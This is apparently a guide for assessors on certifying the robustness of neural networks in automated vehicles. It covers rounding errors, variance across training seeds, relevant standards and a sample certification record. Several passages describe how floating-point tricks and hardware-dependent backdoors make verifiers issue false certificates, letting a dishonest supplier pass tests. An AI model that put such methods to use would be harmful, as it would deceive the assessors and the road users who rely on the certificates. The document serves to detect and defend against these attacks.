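For a certificate based on random noise, the assessor should also check that the bounds include the order-statistic correction for sampling error, and ask how many attempts the developer made. Voráček explains that a developer who fails to certify an input with 100,000 noisy copies can't simply draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up the permitted chance of error. If each test is allowed a 0.1% chance of error, keeping the best of 100 independent attempts could raise the chance of a false certificate to 9.5%.

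### Proofs that fail because of rounding

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. It can't represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

$$(16{,}777{,}216+1)-16{,}777{,}216=0,\qquad (16{,}777{,}216-16{,}777{,}216)+1=1 .$$

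Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to fool networks that a complete verifier had "proved" robust. They darkened each test image until the proof only just succeeded. Then they found the altered image closest to changing the network's answer and made random changes of about two ten-millionths to its pixels, without leaving the perturbation set. With 64 images and five standard ways of running the network, the network misclassified an image that the verifier had ruled out as a counterexample in 82 of 320 cases. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

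Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, because a network's weights can magnify them by any amount. Incomplete verifiers have a larger margin for these errors. CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the darkened digits, so it would not have issued those false certificates. But Jia and Rinard also built a network that made CROWN issue a false certificate.

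Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether the slack in Lipschitz certificates is enough to cover floating-point error. He attacked a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that uses exact arithmetic and has a computer-checked proof of correctness. The certifier still issued false certificates for networks running in single precision, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. Murray found no false certificates for ordinarily trained networks at the radii people normally use.

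Murray then altered the networks. In one that reads handwritten digits, he added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. In single precision, however, the huge values cause rounding errors large enough to change the network's answer. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. On CIFAR-10, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. His search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

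Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in networks that depend on the computer instead of the input. One design adds 512 ones and a huge number, then subtracts the huge number. The result is 512 if the ones are added first and 0 if the huge number comes first, and the network uses it to switch between right and wrong answers. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed this backdoor, although none of the eight computing environments they tried triggered it. Another network classified 98.11% of digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it handled them one at a time.

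How much this matters depends on whether the assessor trusts the supplier. An honestly trained network is unlikely to fail in this way at a useful radius, but a supplier who wants to pass a test can design one that does. Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they note that it becomes easier if the deployed software always performs the same operations in the same order and precision. An assessor can require this, along with a fixed batch size.

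Murray's solution is to add an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz test. The winning class $i^*$ must lead every other class $j$ by

$$F_{i^*}(x)-F_j(x) > L\varepsilon+E ,$$

where $L$ limits how fast this lead can change with the input and $E$ limits the effect of rounding anywhere in the perturbation set. The test takes milliseconds and rejected every certificate that he had refuted. On four of five image networks, it reduced certified accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 36% to 17%, and measuring the actual rounding errors in advance brought it back to 27.5%. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, the method certified nothing. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is not itself verified.

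Few other tools account for rounding in the deployed network. The two papers describe the CROWN verifiers' own arithmetic differently, but both report that these verifiers don't cover the network as it actually runs. ERAN does, but in single precision it proved almost nothing on four of Murray's five image networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead applies general-purpose software verifiers to a network's C code. Half of the software verifiers tested returned a significant number of wrong verdicts, although the paper's benchmark has since helped developers correct most of them.

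In randomized smoothing, rounding inside the network does no harm if the software certifies the network as it runs, because the theorem holds for any base model. But rounding can invalidate the certificate when the software adds noise to the input. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, demonstrated this with a classifier that checks whether $(x-a)+a$ equals $x$. The two are always equal in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the result shows whether $x$ could be the sum of $a$ and some noise. With $a$ at 0.82, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around $a$, even though the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which lies within that radius.

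Voráček and Hein extended the trick to a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Smoothing certified a radius of 3 for all 1,000 test images, but every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use this to pass a test on known images, a risk they compare to the diesel emissions scandal. Their corrected procedure takes almost no extra time for inputs on a fixed grid, such as digital images, and gave ordinary classifiers nearly the same certificates as before.

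Positions in metres don't lie on a grid, but the software could round them to the nearest millimetre before adding noise. For nine positions, rounding can increase the distance between two tracks by up to 4.2 millimetres, so certifying 0.105 metres after rounding would cover changes of up to 0.1 metres before rounding.

The format in which the car stores positions may matter more. Munich lies about 5.3 million metres north of the equator on a common map grid, and single precision stores numbers of that size in steps of half a metre. A predictor that reads raw map coordinates would receive tracks with rounding errors larger than its certified radius. Coordinates relative to the car avoid this problem in single precision, but half precision stores values between 32 and 64 metres in steps of 3.1 centimetres. Rounding alone could then change a nine-position track by up to 6.6 centimetres, two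 thirds of a 0.1-metre radius.

### Variation between training runs

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks with different seeds on handwritten digits and another ten on pictures of the surface of Mars, some of which show frost. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network in a group. The share of images with a certificate varied far more between seeds than accuracy did, which had a standard deviation of only 0.06 percentage points for the digits and 0.2 for Mars.

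| Images | Largest change per pixel | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between two halves of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

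The last column compares each network's results on the first 50 images with its results on the other 50. For digits, a seed that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the Mars images at a limit of 0.0006, doing well on one half did little to predict the result on the other. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may not do well on new data. But with only 100 images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of nearly 5 points at that limit, so there may have been little real difference between the seeds.

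Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 percentage points without giving confidence intervals. They argue that differences between seeds could account for such gains. But they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, whereas many of the surveyed papers use methods designed to make certification succeed, which weakens the comparison. Jia and Rinard trained a small digit classifier for easier verification and proved robustness on 94.6% of test images for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, 14 times the limit at which Le and Cao's networks averaged 54.3%. Networks trained for verification may not vary as much between seeds as Le and Cao's did.

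Le and Cao call their work preliminary and don't say how many seeds or inputs would be enough. That depends on the claim. For a claim about one finished model, other seeds don't matter, but the test inputs must be a random sample of independent cases. With 100 inputs, a developer can estimate the certified share to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence.ّEstimating it to within 3 points takes about 1,070 inputs, and to within 1 point about 9,600. To claim with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs lack a certificate, a developer needs to test 299 inputs and certify all of them, or 2,995 for a claim of fewer than 0.1%.

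Testing a claim that a training method produces robust models also requires several seeds. If the standard deviation is 28.9 points, ten seeds estimate the average only to within about 21 points, and getting within 5 would take about 130 seeds. If it is 5.9 points, ten seeds are enough to get within about 4. It makes sense to train ten networks first and then calculate how many more are needed.

Le and Cao object to picking the seed with the best certified result, because this treats the test set as part of training. A company can still choose its best model if it then measures the certified share on fresh recordings. It has to repeat the certification whenever it retrains the model.

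### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Even a true and representative certificate may do little for security. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure and may even make it less secure.

Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that a certificate can't be used to tell a clean input from an attacked one. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a stop sign until a classifier returns "speed limit". The altered image can have its own certificate, which guarantees that small further changes won't correct the mistake. They conclude that only a missing certificate gives the user reliable information to act on.

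This argument goes too far when the attacker's strength is known. If attackers can change an image by at most 0.4 and the image the car receives has a certified radius of 0.4, the original image lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier would have returned "speed limit" without the attack. The certificate guarantees that no attack of that size changed the answer, although it doesn't reveal whether an attack took place. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant under attacks within the certified limit. Their argument holds when the attacker's strength is unknown, as it often is.

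They also argue that certificates help attackers, who can use the certified radius to skip the region where no adversarial example exists. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This is a sensible precaution, but an attacker who has the model can usually calculate the certificates anyway. Knowing the radius speeds up the attacker's search but can't produce a failure inside the certified region, so the added risk is to inputs with small radii.

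Another objection is that a certificate covers only some kinds of change. An L2 certificate gives much less protection against small changes to every coordinate, and little against a rotated image. Certified radii are also often too small to cover changes that people wouldn't notice. The best reply is to choose the perturbation set from measured errors and realistic attacks, as engineers can for tracks measured in metres. Even then, no certificate prevents an attacker from looking for a kind of change that the set leaves out.

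Cullen and colleagues add that users can't tell which method suits them. Papers rarely compare how much computation different methods need, and most use the same few image collections. The yearly verification competition shows that fair comparisons are possible, but Cullen and colleagues point out that it covers only methods that propagate bounds. A radius of 2 also means little to someone who doesn't know how far apart ordinary inputs lie. These objections have no good general answer, so an assessor should ask for results on the vehicle's own data and computer.

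Certification software is also immature. Cullen and colleagues suggest copying OpenDP, a privacy project whose developers check both code and proofs in the open. Proof assistants have since enabled some progress, but Murray's counterexamples to a formally verified certifier show that a correct program can still rest on a wrong assumption about the hardware.

Finally, they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other precautions, which would make certificates "security theater". They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and answer that false confidence could cancel the benefit. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with evidence about how companies use certificates. Precise wording would remove much of the risk. For example, "certified against tracking errors of up to 10 centimetres" is harder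 to misunderstand than "certified robust".

### What the certificate supports

For the pedestrian at the kerb, a safety case could rest on five claims:

1. The error in her track lies within the perturbation set. Measurements of the tracker support this.
2. No error within that set moves the smoothed prediction outside its box. The certificate supports this.
3. Her true position lies within a stated margin of the prediction from accurate tracks. Recorded outcomes support this.
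4. The planner keeps the car clear of the box and the margin, or slows down. Analysis and driving tests support this.
5. The software detects when it has no usable certificate and responds safely. Tests with missing and damaged tracks support this.

The certificate is often the claim least likely to fail. If tracking errors exceed the limit on 1% of tracks, the margin misses the person being tracked on 10%, and 0.1% of certificates are false, then at least one of the first three claims fails in up to 11.1% of cases. Reducing the rate of false certificates to one in a million would lower this only to 11.0%, so the developer should work on the margin first. If the margin already allows for ordinary tracking errors, the certificate matters mainly when a sensor gets worse or someone deliberately alters the track.

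### What standards and regulations require

None of the main standards and regulations for automated vehicles requires a formal proof that a neural network is robust. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a voluntary 2023 international standard for neural networks in general, describes how to carry out such a proof. Users define a property, such as stability over a stated set of inputs, choose a suitable formal method and apply it at the relevant stages of the system's life. A developer who claims to follow the standard must use formal methods, but the standard sets no minimum radius or pass mark.

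ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken, such as a predictor misjudging a pedestrian. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger these hazards, reduce the risk, and show through analysis and testing that the remaining risk is acceptable in both known and unknown scenarios. A certificate of robustness to tracking error can support this work. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, which fall under vehicle cybersecurity.

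ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies specifically to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the AI system, suitable data, verification and validation, monitoring after release, and an assurance argument that links the evidence to the requirements. Formal verification is one possible source of evidence. The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional type of publication that ISO must replace or withdraw within six years.

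UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers products that operate without a human driver. It is built around the safety case and requires claims, arguments, evidence and an independent assessment. Developers must also monitor indicators that would show if the argument no longer holds in operation. They can choose their own technical methods, so a certificate is acceptable evidence but not required.

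UN Regulation No. 157 has been in force since 2021 and is binding in countries that apply it. It covers automated lane keeping on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited, so a certificate for a pedestrian predictor has little relevance to it. Manufacturers must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and authorities audit their safety management and test the vehicle. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving that would require a safety case and in-service monitoring. If adopted then, it would take effect in early 2027 at the earliest, so an assessor should check its final text and status.

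Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article doesn't require a formal proof. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

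Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars that need EU type approval. The Act leaves them to vehicle law and obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore can't use a robustness certificate to prove compliance with Article 15, and an assessor can't reject a car under that article for lacking one.

### A completed record

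The example below is for an invented predictor and shows how much detail an assessor needs.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Smoothed pedestrian predictor, release 4.2, consisting of a denoiser, a base model and the median of 2,000 noisy copies at a sigma of 0.2 m. File hashes match those in the vehicle. |
| Arithmetic | Single precision and a fixed batch size. Positions are relative to the car and rounded to 1 mm, with a noise procedure that remains valid under rounding. |
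| Inputs | 3,000 pedestrians recorded in daylight in two cities, with one nine-position track each. The developer used none of them for training or for choosing the seed. |
| Perturbation set | Changes to the pedestrian's own track with an L2 length of up to 0.1 m, certified at 0.105 m to allow for rounding. |
| Property | The exact median of each of the 24 predicted coordinates stays within its bounds. The final box measures at most 1.2 m from centre to corner. |
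| Confidence | 99.9% for the 48 bounds of each track together, from the first and only attempt. |
| Test result | The final box met the size limit and the measured tracking error was at most 0.1 m for 2,790 pedestrians (93%). The share on similar streets is at least 92%, with 95% confidence. |
| Attack test | No attack on the deployed software moved a prediction outside its box by more than the sampling error of the median. |
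| Exclusions | Missed detections, swapped identities, errors in neighbours' tracks, larger attacks, night, bad weather, other cities, sampling error in the median that the car computes, and predictions that are stable but wrong. |
| Claim supported | On similar streets in daylight, a tracking error of up to 0.1 m does not move the exact smoothed prediction outside the box that the planner receives, with 99.9% confidence for each track. |
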